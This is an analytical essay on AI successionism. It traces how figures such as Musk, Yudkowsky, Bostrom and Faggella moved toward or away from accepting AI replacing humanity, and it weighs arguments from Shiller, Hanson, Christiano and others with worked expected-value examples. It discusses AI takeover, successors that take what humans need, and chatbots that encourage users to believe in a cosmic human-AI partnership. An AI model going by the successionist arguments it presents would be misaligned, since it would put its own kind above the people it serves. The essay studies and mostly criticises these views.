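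In Banks's novels the AIs make nearly all the important decisions. Musk therefore seems to have moved from wanting people to join the leading minds to wanting people to live well under them. This is a mild succession view, since AI takes the lead and humans survive. The evidence does not support the stronger claim that he wants humans gone. His business interests also changed. In 2014 he was warning about other people's AI, but by 2026 he owned a company that was racing to build superintelligence and had good reason to describe its arrival as a success.

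### Yudkowsky's move in the opposite direction

Eliezer Yudkowsky went from welcoming AI successors to leading the campaign against building them. He joined the Extropians' mailing list as a teenager in the 1990s. His early essays, beginning with *Staring into the Singularity* (1996), urged people to create smarter-than-human minds as soon as possible. In the late 1990s he wrote that his first loyalty was to the Singularity, the arrival of such minds, and that he would side with them over humanity if he had to choose. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute to help build such a mind.

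In a series of autobiographical essays in 2008, he reconstructed the reasoning behind this. It went roughly as follows.

1. Either some things are truly worth doing or nothing is.
2. If some things are, a mind far smarter than ours will discover what they are and do them, even if that means replacing us.
3. If nothing is, then our survival isn't worth anything either.
4. So we lose nothing that matters by building the smartest possible mind.

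The second step is mistaken because a mind could understand what people mean by "good" and not care about it, just as an atheist can understand a religion's rules without wanting to follow them. Yudkowsky realized this in the early 2000s. If intelligence does not bring good goals with it, a superintelligence might replace us with something of no value. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he argued that a future would have to inherit human values in some detail to be worth much. In 2025, he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

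Yudkowsky changed his mind more about what AI would be like than about whether humans are replaceable. In a 2025 interview with Dan Faggella, he said that he would sacrifice humanity if that were the only way, and a reliable one, to fill the universe with superintelligences that cared about one another and enjoyed themselves. He added that we don't face that choice. Because of this answer, Torres counts him as a pro-extinctionist today, even setting aside the pro-successor views of his youth. But although Yudkowsky would accept a worthy successor in a thought experiment, he is a strange ally for successionists because he spends his life trying to stop the successors that companies are actually building.

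The same interview was about making humans more intelligent, which Yudkowsky considers a safer route than AI. He has moved from AI towards human enhancement, the opposite of the shift transhumanists are supposed to have made.

### People who mostly stayed where they were

Hans Moravec held both ideas from the start. *Mind Children* described both uploading and machine heirs, and he had already written about machines as our descendants in a 1979 essay for the magazine *Analog*. In *Robot* (1999) he wrote in more detail about ordinary people, proposing that they retire on Earth and live off taxes on fully automated companies while "Exes", or ex-humans, leave for space with the machines. If anything, ordinary humans fare better in this book than in *Mind Children*, where they fade away.

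Ray Kurzweil has predicted since at least *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) that humans will merge with AI, and his decision to advise a brain-interface company in 2026 suggests he has not changed his mind. He expects the machine part of us to become vastly larger than the biological part, but he considers it human because humans created it and it grows out of our civilisation. Someone with a stricter definition of "human" could describe the future he hopes for as one in which AI has replaced us.

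Nick Bostrom's views have developed in several directions. His main fear about successors goes back to *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), where he warned that competition among digital minds might favour those that worked efficiently and had no need for play, art or even consciousness. The result could be a highly advanced economy with nobody in it to enjoy the benefits. In *Superintelligence* (2014) he compared such a future to a Disneyland without children. In both works he thought this would be a disaster, however intelligent the machines were.

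Bostrom later paid more attention to what we might owe conscious machines. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), he and Carl Shulman argued that some digital minds could have stronger moral claims than ours. They took the coexistence view and looked for arrangements under which humans and digital minds could both do well. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom asks what people would do with their lives after AI had solved every practical problem, which assumes that people still exist.

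Bostrom has also become more willing to take risks for the sake of speed. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003) he argued that someone who cares about all possible future lives should put safety far ahead of speed, because even a delay of millions of years would cost less than a small increase in the chance of extinction. He noted that speed would matter more to someone who cared mainly about people who already exist. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) takes up that second point of view. Everybody now alive will die fairly soon without radical medical progress, and superintelligence might deliver it. In the simplest version of the sum, a person with $L_0$ years left without superintelligence, and $L_1$ years if it goes well, gains on average as long as the chance $p$ that it kills her straight away satisfies

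$$p < 1 - \frac{L_0}{L_1}$$

Judged only by expected years of life, someone with 40 years left who could hope for 1,000 could accept a risk of death of up to 96 percent. Bostrom's own models also account for quality of life, people's aversion to risk and the safety gained by waiting. In these models, the best choice is often to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully.

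Such conclusions strike many people as reckless, but they are not successionist. A successor that killed everyone would add nothing to $L_1$, however happy or brilliant it was. The argument works only if the people taking the risk survive to enjoy the extra years, as transhumanists originally hoped to do.

Dan Faggella is a better candidate for someone who changed his mind. He interviewed scientists about brain implants and wrote about enhancing human minds in the 2010s, before he made "worthy successor" his main theme in the 2020s. That order is consistent with a shift from enhancement to succession, but he seems to have been interested in enhancement largely as a way to create minds greater than ours, and AI is another way to do that. He may have changed his mind more about the most likely way to create such minds than about the goal itself.

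Of these people, Musk and perhaps Faggella moved towards succession, and Yudkowsky moved away from it. The group is too small and too famous to represent transhumanists in general, but if there had been a mass conversion, we would expect more of the movement's best-known thinkers to have changed their minds.

### How common the succession view is

At the New York symposium of September 2025, Vox's reporter met people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that help shape US policy on AI. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the room that he wanted AI to remain a tool that helps humans flourish. Faggella called him brave and said it was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree with Carson. Vox concluded that successionism is "not a fringe view" and is becoming highly influential.

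An invitation-only event about worthy successors cannot show that the view is common. Faggella was an organiser, so the guests were not a random sample, and the article gives no count of how many agreed with him. Some employees of AI companies may have attended out of curiosity. Not everyone there accepted the label "AI successionist", and some were transhumanists who hoped to keep a version of humanity going. Faggella's joke to Carson also suggests that such gatherings are rare.

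In an October 2025 essay, Price calls people who hold such views "Cheerful Apocalyptics" and says their position is niche but has influential believers. His main example is Richard Sutton, a computer scientist based in Canada who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Price asked whether Sutton would be at peace with AIs that decided to wipe out humanity. Sutton replied that there was nothing "sacred about human DNA", and that it would be OK if we really were keeping the universe from being the best it could be.

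Price also spoke to Jaron Lanier, a virtual-reality pioneer who works at Microsoft. Lanier said AI researchers often discussed such ideas over dinner, and that some thought having children made people too committed to the human species. He estimated that only a few actually believed this, but said they held very influential positions. His estimate is an impression from parties and conferences, and he may remember the worst examples best because he considers the idea crazy.

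The journalist Jasmine Sun has probably listened to more AI researchers on this subject than any other writer. In an interview recorded in June 2026, she told Qureshi that several prominent people had expressed what she calls "successionist-lite" views, meaning that they didn't care whether humans stayed in charge or even preferred AI. At one workshop, a man told her that while everyone else worried about what would happen to humans, he worried that "the monkeys", meaning humans, would still be running things. Another influential person admitted being much more interested in what AIs would do with each other in a thousand years than in what would happen to humans next year.

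Sun said she did not think this was a majority or even a common belief within the AI companies. Her evidence is off the record, so nobody can check it or ask the speakers what they meant. The man who worried about the monkeys objected to human rule, which is different from wanting humans dead. Sun also describes a culture in which people win status by sounding ruthless, so some of what she and Lanier heard may have been showing off. Start-ups in that culture boast that they will replace all human labour, and "doomer" is the worst thing to be called.

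All three accounts suggest that the view is a minority one with some powerful supporters. They don't measure how common it is, because they depend on who was willing to talk to a reporter. They also can't show a trend, since nobody collected comparable anecdotes ten years earlier.

A survey could give better evidence, but the large surveys of AI researchers have asked different questions. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers about the long-run effects of advanced AI. Respondents divided 100 percent among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", and the survey gave human extinction as an example of an extremely bad one. The median answer for that outcome was 5 percent. These answers show how likely researchers think a disaster is, but a successionist who expected AI to replace us and welcomed it would have had trouble answering, because the survey classed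 extinction as extremely bad.

Any survey would also have to define the view, and a small change of wording could greatly change the result. In October 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander published an open letter to the psychologist Steven Pinker. Alexander wants superintelligence to be built after scientists have had enough time to make it safe, and thinks banning it forever would condemn us to permanent childhood or an early grave. His letter refers to a plan called *AI 2040*. According to Torres, people in that plan willingly hand all power to trustworthy AIs, which then create a utopia for them. A reader, Will Solfiac, wrote that it was shocking how many people in AI safety preferred this to humans carrying on by themselves.

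If successionism includes wanting AI to govern a world full of happy humans, it may be quite common among people who worry about AI risk, and Musk holds it too. Few people are known to support a version that accepts human extinction. A headline about successionism spreading could refer to either version, and people who fear the extinction version may wrongly conclude that half of the AI safety community supports it.

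### Four explanations

**AI overtook the alternatives.** In 2005 it was reasonable to expect implants, uploading and AI to arrive at roughly the same time. By 2026 AI could do much of a programmer's job, while the best implants let paralysed people move a cursor and nobody had emulated a worm's nervous system. A transhumanist who wanted to be among the greatest minds of the future had to accept that AI would probably reach that level before enhanced humans did.

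This fits Musk well. The technology for his merger plan was not going to be ready in time, and he now talks about living under AI's protection. But others responded differently to the same news. Yudkowsky concluded that governments should stop the development of superintelligence and that humans should become smarter first, while Kurzweil took another job in brain interfaces. The speed of AI progress explains why people had to reconsider, but whether they accepted succession depended on what they already valued and whether they thought AI could be stopped.

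There is little sign in these biographies that looser views of personal identity led people to accept AI successors. The link is philosophically plausible, since a person who cares less about whether her future self is strictly her might come to care less about whether the future contains any humans. But Moravec was writing about machines as our descendants in 1979, nine years before *Mind Children* set out his theory that a person is a pattern, so the theory does not seem to have led him to that view. Page and Sutton reportedly argue that species and DNA don't matter morally, which they could believe without any theory of personal identity. Perhaps less famous people changed their minds this way, but nobody has documented it.

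**Builders needed to ease their consciences.** On one account, the belief that AI is our rightful heir spreads because it makes people feel better, whether or not it is true. Many people who develop AI know the argument that minds much more powerful than ours would be hard to control. They build it anyway, which is uncomfortable because, like most people, they want to think of themselves as good. The belief removes this discomfort by letting them see their work as helping the universe take its next step rather than gambling with everyone's lives. It also consoles people who are sad at the thought of becoming obsolete and reassures those who want to be on the winning side of history.

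Chatbots may contribute to this shift. Users become attached to chatbots that claim to be conscious or talk about a cosmic partnership between humans and AI, and may spread these ideas. Partnership is a milder idea than replacement, but it makes replacement sound less alarming.

The account is psychologically plausible, but it explains less than it seems to. Samuel Butler and J. D. Bernal imagined machine successors without having any AI projects to feel guilty about. People who do build AI can also ease their consciences in other ways. Sun found that researchers justified their work by saying that AI would benefit humanity, that someone would build it anyway, or that they needed to make money before AI left everyone else in a permanent underclass. These excuses are far more popular than successionism and much easier to defend to other people, and the account doesn't explain why a few people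 chose successionism instead.

This theory can be tested. If it is right, researchers should become more successionist after they join an AI company, and more so than people who know just as much about AI but don't build it. Without such evidence, the same explanation can be applied to anyone's beliefs. A person who is certain that AI will kill everyone may also find some comfort in that belief, because it means she isn't to blame for failing to prevent it. Finding a comforting motive for a belief doesn't show that the belief is false, so the successionists' arguments still need to be answered.

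**New people arrived.** The remaining possibility is that most successionists were never transhumanists in the usual sense. Sutton came to the subject as an AI researcher, known for his work on reinforcement learning, the study of how machines learn from trial and reward. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist, launched effective accelerationism, or "e/acc", in 2022. Its supporters want to develop advanced AI as fast as possible, and Verdon wrote that the movement "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Neither man had to give up a hope of merging with AI or uploading his mind to reach his position.

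Verdon's movement brought such ideas to a much larger audience. Vox notes that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen listed its thinkers among his "patron saints", and that Garry Tan, the head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in his social media profile and invested in Verdon's company. This is good evidence that the slogan became fashionable, but weaker evidence of support for AI succeeding humans, because a person can use "e/acc" to mean only that he likes technology and dislikes regulation.

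The arrival of new people, together with older figures like Moravec who always held both views, probably explains more of the change than conversions do. The growth of the AI industry makes this more likely. The Extropians were a small group of enthusiasts, whereas the AI companies of 2026 recruited thousands of people for their technical skills. Even if the share of AI researchers who would welcome machine successors had stayed the same, many more researchers would now hold that view, and they would have far more power to act on it. Interviews asking successionists what they believed ten years earlier could settle the matter.

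## The argument that AI successors could be worth more than humans

Successionists may hold their view because it comforts them, but they also have an argument for it that is harder to dismiss. The argument starts from the transhumanist principle that a being's species doesn't affect its moral standing.

1. A being's moral worth depends on its capacities, such as the capacity to feel, understand and enjoy things, and not on its species.
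2. AIs could have much more of what matters than humans do.
3. We should bring about the better of two futures, at least if doing so costs us little.
4. So we should accept replacement by AIs if it would make the future better.

Ordinary transhumanism includes the argument that we should become posthuman because posthumanity would be a better state than present humanity. Vaccari (2019) calls this the Posthuman Beneficence Argument and questions it in *Why Should We Become Posthuman?* A transhumanist who accepts it already holds something close to the third step.

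### Shiller's version and Faggella's

*In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), by the philosopher Derek Shiller, is the most careful defence of replacement. Shiller argues that once we can design artificial creatures that have significantly better lives than we do and use resources more efficiently, we should "engineer the extinction of the human race" to make room for them.

Shiller assumes that engineers will be able to give artificial minds anything that matters in natural ones, including consciousness, love and a sense of beauty. He also assumes that they will find it fairly easy to leave out our defects. Humans age, fall ill and treat each other cruelly because evolution selected our ancestors for survival, not well-being, and a designer would not have to copy these traits.

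Shiller then needs a principle about what we owe the future. This is difficult because our choices affect who will exist. If a country keeps burning coal, people will meet and have children at different times than if it had stopped, so different children will be born. Those who grow up in the hotter world can't say the policy made them worse off, because they would not exist without it. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Most people still think it is wrong to ruin the climate for a small gain, and Shiller calls the rule behind this judgement the Future Nonmaleficence Principle.

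Shiller argues that anyone who accepts that rule should also accept its positive counterpart, the Future Beneficence Principle. Under this principle, we should greatly improve the well-being of future generations when we can do so with comparatively little sacrifice, even if this changes who exists. If burning coal harms no particular person, the objection to it must be that it leads to less well-being overall. It would be odd if we had a reason to avoid lowering that total but no reason to raise it. Shiller adds that nearly every major policy does some harm in the far future, so if benefits to future people didn't count, we could hardly do anything.

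The philosopher Julian Savulescu had already argued that parents should choose, from the children they could have, the one who can expect the best life. Shiller extends this to a whole generation. He argues that the land, energy and effort that would support human children could support artificial ones with better lives, so we should choose the artificial ones.

The extinction Shiller proposes would involve no killing or force. Each human generation could be smaller than the last, and the final one would have artificial progeny for company. He claims that replacing ourselves would be "the good and decent thing" to do, but leaves open whether refusing would be wrong. He thinks a right to reproductive freedom may entitle people to have human children anyway.

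A transhumanist would ask why we shouldn't improve humans instead. Shiller answers that it is probably easier to build good lives from scratch than to repair bodies that weren't designed for easy repair, and that even perfected humans would need food, space and farmland. Another objection is that struggle and imperfection make life meaningful. He replies that it would be a remarkable coincidence if we had exactly the right amount of misery, and that designers could give AIs whatever limits were good for them. He grants that humans add to the world's diversity, but thinks artificial creatures could differ from one another far more than people do, and that small communities of humans would be enough to preserve our contribution.

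In a footnote, Shiller considers replacing all animal life on Earth with artificial creatures, and finds this about as plausible as the case for replacing humans. The successors would have the same reason to let themselves be replaced once somebody could design a better mind. Shiller accepts that readers may treat the paper as a reason to reject one of its assumptions.

The popular version of this argument is Dan Faggella's idea of a "worthy successor", an AI that deserves to inherit the future. His two main criteria are that the AI is conscious and that it has "autopoiesis", by which he means the ability to keep developing and to generate new powers and new kinds of experience. Faggella calls these powers "potentia", a term from the philosopher Spinoza that Shapiro describes as "the spark of life".

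The successors Shiller describes would be better off by standards we already accept, such as happiness, wisdom and health. Faggella expects most of what is valuable to lie beyond what humans can imagine, which makes his criteria much harder to apply. If an AI did things that looked pointless or horrible to us, we couldn't tell whether it had discovered a higher value or gone wrong. Faggella does not think every powerful AI would qualify, and he has called the current race to build one reckless.

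### Is it a prejudice to prefer humans?

Peter Singer popularized the term "speciesism" in *Animal Liberation* (1975), which compared it to racism and sexism. He wanted people to take animal suffering seriously. Successionists, like Larry Page in his quarrel with Musk, use the word against people who don't want AI to replace humans.

In *The Human Prejudice*, an essay in a 2006 collection, the British philosopher Bernard Williams rejected the comparison between putting humans first and racism. He denied that people who put humans first must think humans are important to the universe. In his view nothing is important to the universe, because it has no point of view. Humans are important to us, and we are the ones deciding what to do. Williams also thought that "she's a human being" is enough to explain why someone pulled her out of a river. Racists, by contrast, usually feel they have to back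 up "she's white" with a further claim, such as that other people are less intelligent.

Williams imagined wise and benevolent aliens who conclude that this part of the universe will never go well until they remove us. He thought "Which side are you on?" would be the only question left to ask any humans who found the aliens' reasoning sound and offered to help.

In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), Scott Alexander imagines an alien fleet on its way to kill everyone and take Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than us and presumably conscious, with hopes and dreams. If a computer virus could stop them, Alexander bets that even Larry Page would want us to use it. He adds that it would be very strange to call Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out.

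Singer replied to Williams that people ask which side someone is on during wars and ethnic conflicts, to make doubters look like traitors. He has a point, since a person can be on a side that is in the wrong. Alexander's example also helps the defenders of partiality less than it seems to, because it supports a right of self-defence, which doesn't depend on humans being worth more than anyone else. We would be justified in stopping the alien fleet because it is coming to kill us, just as we would be if the attackers were human. If the aliens only wanted to settle an empty planet nearby, people who destroyed their ships would be the aggressors, however loyal they were to their species.

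The AI researcher Nina Panickssery defends partiality towards humans in *Why I am not a successionist*. She concedes that it would be hard to justify a definition of moral value that counts only biological humans. She opposes AI succession because she prefers her own kind, a preference she compares to love of family. She would not sterilise or kill her relatives so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place, and she sees no reason to treat her species differently.

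Panickssery would accept humans changing very gradually, if each generation came from the last and endorsed the next, as when apes evolved into humans. She contrasts this with a story in which chimps raise llamas for meat. The llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet. Even if the llamas were better than the chimps in every way, they would have replaced the chimps rather than improved them.

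She calls her preference biologically hardwired, and one reader objected that he also had a hardwired urge to hurt people who opposed him, which he worked hard to suppress. An instinct can't justify anything unless we endorse it. Another reader replied that the urge to hurt people gets in the way of our other goals, while love for our own kind doesn't have to. That is true as long as there is room for both humans and AIs. If there isn't, a person who values happiness in all its forms will have to give up some of it to stay loyal to humans.

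People already accept partiality within limits. A parent may feed her own child first, but she may not steal another child's dinner. Similarly, people may refuse to give up their future to AIs they don't love, but they may not mistreat conscious AIs that already exist. And a person who feels no closer to the humans of the year 12,000 than to the AIs of that year has no personal reason to prefer the humans.

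Vox makes a similar point to Williams's, that value is always value to someone, and "we're valuable to us". This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the universe wants better minds. It doesn't answer Shiller, because the successors' happiness would be good for the successors themselves.

### Could an AI matter more than a person?

Even if species is irrelevant to moral worth, it doesn't follow that a being with more intelligence or feeling has more moral worth. In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel discusses how such a being might.

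Most simply, an AI could be worth more than a human if it had far more of whatever gives humans their moral standing, such as the capacity for pleasure, for reasoning or for friendship and creative play. But we don't generally think that people with intense emotions deserve more consideration than calm people, or that a brilliant logician's life matters more than her neighbour's. Most of us seem to believe in a threshold above which everyone counts equally. If that is right, an AI far above the threshold would still only be our equal.

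Schwitzgebel also considers an AI with some capacity that we can't conceive of, just as a sea turtle can't conceive of cryptocurrency. Anyone who thinks only one thing matters, such as pleasure, can deny that such a capacity matters in itself, but someone who thinks several things matter has no clear reason to assume that humans have all of them.

AIs may not come in countable units. Schwitzgebel imagines a being that can split into a hundred copies and later merge again. It's unclear whether we should give it the weight of one person, a hundred people or something in between. If it counts as a hundred, it could outweigh a village by splitting before a decision and merging afterwards.

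The threshold undermines the idea that a superior being has a better claim to exist than we do. It weakens Shiller's argument less, because that argument doesn't require AIs to have higher standing. Doctors who can save only one of two patients of equal standing may reasonably choose the one who will live longer. Shiller could likewise say that humans and AIs have equal standing, but that a given amount of energy and land would produce more well-being if it went to AIs.

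### Successors that feel nothing

AIs can have more of what matters only if they have experiences. Bostrom's "Disneyland without children", a technologically advanced society with no conscious beings in it, could come about without anybody choosing it. If consciousness used computing power but added nothing to output, owners of digital workers would do best by copying the ones without it.

Whether that would happen depends on what consciousness is, which philosophers and neuroscientists still dispute. Alexander describes a lucky case, where any information processing advanced enough to outcompete us is conscious, and an unlucky one, where only a tiny share of useful processing is. He thinks erasing consciousness from the universe might be a total loss.

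Talking to an AI may not tell us whether it has an inner life. Susan Schneider and Edwin Turner proposed a test in which examiners ask an AI whether it thinks of itself as more than its physical self, and how it understands ideas such as reincarnation and swapping bodies. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) point out in *Human Extinction and AI* that advanced language models could easily pass unless developers restricted what the models learned, because human writing is full of such ideas, so an AI could describe a rich inner life without having one.

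Shiller calls doubts about machine consciousness very reasonable, especially the doubt that we could ever know whether a machine is conscious. But he thinks they don't affect the moral question, since a better theory of consciousness might one day resolve them. Faggella can also reply that an unconscious AI fails his first criterion. Both replies defend the argument by making it conditional on AI being conscious. But if a civilisation handed everything to unconscious machines, nobody would be left to notice the mistake, and neither reply would help people who had to decide before a better theory was available.

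### Successors that want worthless things

Conscious successors could also use the universe badly. In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky compared human values to a telephone number. If you dial nine of the ten digits correctly, you don't reach someone who is 90 percent like your friend. He imagined minds with nearly all our values but no sense of boredom, which might find the best experience and repeat it until the stars burned out. They would be conscious and contented, but most people would think nearly everything worth having was missing.

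Alexander notes that some of the things we admire are more likely to survive than others. Any ambitious mind will study physics, because it is useful. Music seems to be a side effect of how human brains happen to work, so a system that developers had optimised hard for one goal might have no use for it. He would also more readily accept successors who were clearly distinct individuals, but it isn't clear whether many cooperating AIs would be more like a nation or a hive mind.

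Shiller avoids this problem by assuming that designers can choose their creations' traits. Developers in 2026 can't do that; they train AIs on vast amounts of data and then test what they have made.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, replies differently in arguing for a handover to AIs that pursue the good. It argues that human values will also change greatly over thousands of years, and that a future under human control may be far worse than it could be, so AIs with somewhat alien values only need to produce a better future than humans would. This weakens Yudkowsky's argument, which assumes that humans would protect what we now value. But our descendants would probably keep the parts of our values that come from biology, such as boredom and the love of children, even as their laws and religions changed, while an AI might lack those parts from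 the start.

In his 2018 essay *When is Unaligned AI Morally Valuable?*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked which AIs would be "good successors", meaning AIs that we could reasonably hand the world to even though they were not trying to do what we want. He separated this from the question of which AIs deserve our sympathy. It would be wrong to hurt an AI that can suffer, but that AI might still want a future with nothing good in it.

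Christiano noticed that many people expected to be happy for our AI descendants whatever they chose to do. He thought these people were comparing AIs to children, and that corporations were just as good a comparison. We can imagine AI children spreading through the universe and making some strange equivalent of art, but we can just as easily imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through it and pursuing some strange equivalent of profit. It is far from obvious that this profit-seeking would be worth anything.

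He thought an AI might be a good successor without being obedient. Minds that had evolved and formed societies much as we did might qualify, and he wanted philosophers to work out which others would. If they succeeded, people would have a fallback if aligning AI proved too hard. But the work would be difficult. Alexander suspects it is the same work as making an AI we could trust to decide humanity's fate, in which case successionism doesn't avoid the alignment problem.

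In an interview for Faggella's series, *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the “Successor”*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith suggested another answer, that the successor could be a civilisation that uses AI to become wiser. An advantage is that nobody has to decide now which kind of mind should inherit everything.

### Does a better future justify the exchange?

Even if the successors would be conscious and wise, it might be wrong to replace humans with them. The philosopher Jan Narveson argued in the 1970s that we have a moral reason to make people happy, but no moral reason for or against creating happy people. Person-affecting views like this one hold that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. On these views, we wouldn't wrong the AIs by not creating them, because beings who never exist miss nothing.

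Shiller designed his argument partly to withstand this objection. Some generation will follow ours anyway, and he asks which one it should be, as we do when we choose a climate policy, not whether we should add happy beings to the world for their own sake. A strict person-affecting theorist has to say that climate policy harms none of the people who owe their existence to it, which few philosophers want to accept. Someone who rejects Shiller's principle therefore needs a theory that condemns ruining the climate but doesn't favour better-off AIs over human children.

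His claim that we would lose little by being replaced is easier to attack. For many people, having children and grandchildren is among the most important things they do. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argued in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) that much else would also lose its point if we knew humanity was about to end. He imagined a world in which everyone becomes infertile but nobody dies early. Cancer research, political reform and even writing novels would seem much less worthwhile, because people do these things partly for those who come after them. Shiller could answer that AI descendants would carry on our projects. But they wouldn't need cancer research, and although they might well read our novels, people who wanted human readers would still feel the loss.

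Another objection to the argument is based on rights. Most people think a surgeon may not kill one healthy patient to save five others with her organs. If rights can forbid killing someone even to save more lives, they can surely forbid killing people so that new beings can exist. Alexander appeals to the basic rights of life, liberty and property, and says that aliens who wanted to kill us would not be as superior as they thought. He would be most willing to accept AI successors that didn't take over by force.

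Shiller agrees that force would be wrong, so he and a defender of rights disagree only about the peaceful case. If people freely stop having human children, that violates nobody's rights, so the defender of rights would call it permissible, while Shiller would call it good. But his argument alone doesn't explain why force would be wrong. Someone who accepted only the four steps at the start, and thought the harm to us was small compared with the gain, could conclude that a few people's refusal should not delay a much better future.

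### A worked example

Suppose that humanity's whole future is worth 1 unit if humans keep it, and that AI successors would be worth 100 units if they were conscious and nothing if they weren't. Suppose also that there is a 10 percent chance they would be conscious.

On a total-value view, we should choose whichever option has the most expected well-being, no matter who has it. Replacement has an expected value of

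$$0.1 \times 100 + 0.9 \times 0 = 10$$

This expected value is ten times that of a human future, so on this view replacement is better, even though it will probably leave a universe in which nobody feels anything. Keeping humans would be the better choice only if the chance of AI consciousness were below 1 percent.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that conscious successors would have good lives. Suppose instead that their lives could go as badly as they could go well, at minus 100 units, and let $g$ be the chance that they go well. Replacement then beats a human future only if

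$$0.1 \times \left[100g - 100(1-g)\right] > 1$$

which requires $g$ to be more than 0.55. With even odds of heaven and hell, the expected value of replacement is zero and the total-value view favours humans.

If scientists could learn for certain whether the AIs were conscious, we could wait for the answer and replace ourselves only if they were. The expected value would be $0.1 \times 100 + 0.9 \times 1 = 10.9$. So someone who cares only about total value should wait, unless waiting would destroy more than about 8 percent of the future's value.

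On a person-affecting view, most of these numbers don't matter. About eight billion people are alive. If they have 40 years left on average, killing them would take away 320 billion years of life, and the happiness of beings who would not otherwise exist can't make up for that, even if the successors were worth a million units. But this view doesn't protect humanity as a species, because replacement would not be worse for anyone if everyone alive were content to have no children.

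A rights-based view also forbids killing, though some of its supporters allow exceptions to prevent a catastrophe. Failing to create happier beings doesn't seem to be such a catastrophe, since it leaves nobody dead or in pain.

| View | AIs kill people or take what they need to live | People freely stop having human children |
|---|---|---|
| Total value | Accept, if the expected gain outweighs the lives lost | Accept |
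| Person-affecting | Reject | Neutral, or against if people now alive would mind |
| Rights-based | Reject | Permit but do not require |

The views disagree less if humans can keep part of the universe. Suppose humans keep 1 percent of all resources, AIs get the rest, and value is proportional to resources. The expected value is $0.01 \times 1 + 0.99 \times 10 = 9.91$, less than 1 percent below the 10 expected from full replacement, so only an extreme commitment to efficiency would favor exterminating humanity for the difference.

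Forethought proposes a deal of this kind, in which present values govern the space around us and distant regions are used to produce as much value as possible. A reader of Panickssery's essay suggested putting the border a billion light years away. Another replied that ordinary people don't want to risk everything they care about to give someone else a small chance of utopia. The deal would work only if the AIs kept to it. Sharing space also cannot settle every disagreement, because a person who thinks digital suffering is an atrocity will object to it even in another galaxy.

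### Successors as a last resort

The objections to replacement mostly concern what humans would lose, so they weaken if humans are going to die out anyway. Lavazza and Vilaça consider a slow catastrophe that people can no longer stop or escape, such as runaway climate change or a series of incurable viruses. They think that humans have great value, perhaps cosmic value if no other intelligent life exists, and that we should try to pass some of it on.

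In the worked example, the human future would then be worth close to zero instead of 1, so even a small chance of conscious successors would be better than nothing. Panickssery agrees that it is worth trying to build a worthy successor if extinction is almost inevitable. She objects only to choosing extinction because the successor would be better.

Lavazza and Vilaça doubt that anyone could soon build conscious successors, so they propose humanoid robots that learn to imitate particular people. Their model is Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother plans for a robot to take the place of her dying daughter. A robot would learn a person's memories, manners and affections by observing the person and studying records of their life, without a brain scan. The person would still die, and the robot would continue their life only as a detailed likeness.

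They argue that even robots that felt nothing would preserve part of our value. The robots could behave generously, advance knowledge and perhaps restart biological life from chemicals, so that conscious beings might evolve again. Restarting life is the most convincing example, because it gives the robots something valuable to achieve. Without it, kindness among unconscious robots seems to have little value, since no one would experience it.

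People would also have to choose whom to copy. Lavazza and Vilaça ask whether the old should have priority because they have experienced more, whether criminals should be left out, and whether a population of gentle Klaras would flourish. They doubt that voters could agree in time, and suggest a machine-learning system that would select the traits with as little bias as possible. But data can't show whether kindness matters more than toughness. The people who trained the system would have to decide that, and nobody would be left to correct a bad decision.

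Timing is also a difficulty, because a sudden disaster such as nuclear war would leave no time to build successors. People would have to build them in advance, while humans were still flourishing. Somebody would also have to declare that extinction had become inevitable, and anyone who already preferred the successors would have a reason to declare it too early.

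## The arguments from descent, inevitability and cosmic purpose

Someone who doubts that AIs would be worth more than humans may still accept AI succession for reasons that don't depend on comparing their worth. She may think that AIs are our children and should live as they choose, that nobody can stop them from taking over, or that building AIs is part of the universe's natural course.

### Are AIs our descendants?

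Hans Moravec called intelligent machines our "mind children" because they would inherit our culture. The economist Robin Hanson, who worked as an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993, takes the comparison to children more literally. His essay *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023) argues roughly as follows.

1. A person's "genes", in a broad sense, are whatever parts of her shape her own behaviour and that of her descendants.
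2. For at least ten thousand years, most human genes in this sense have been in culture, not DNA.
3. Developers are giving AIs human traits such as laughter, friendship, music and law, and AIs will tend to pass these on to the AIs they help build.
4. So AIs will carry our genes and are "literally our descendants".
5. Natural selection favours creatures that side with their descendants, even very strange ones.
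6. So people who fight AIs because they are strange are making an evolutionary mistake.

Hanson compares people who fear AI to someone who would ban leaving Earth in case the inhabitants of space one day outnumbered and killed those who stayed behind. He says that before anybody lives in space, evolution gives us no general reason to favour one kind of descendant over another.

He makes an exception for people who expect their own descendants to be less suited to space than other people's. Applied to AI, this exception seems to cover nearly everyone who has children, since few people expect their grandchildren to outcompete superintelligent machines. Even if natural selection did favour siding with AIs, we would not have to do so, just as people who use contraception go against natural selection without making a mistake.

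*Are AIs really our descendants? (2024)* argues that Hanson confuses cultural descent with genetic descent. Hanson could reply that genetic descent doesn't preserve much of a person either. A child gets half of a parent's DNA, a grandchild about a quarter, and a descendant $n$ generations later about $1/2^n$, which is less than 0.1 percent after ten generations. A composer might well leave more of herself in her symphonies than in such a distant descendant. But the rest of that descendant's DNA also comes from humans, so he will still have a human brain and human wants, which an AI might lack.

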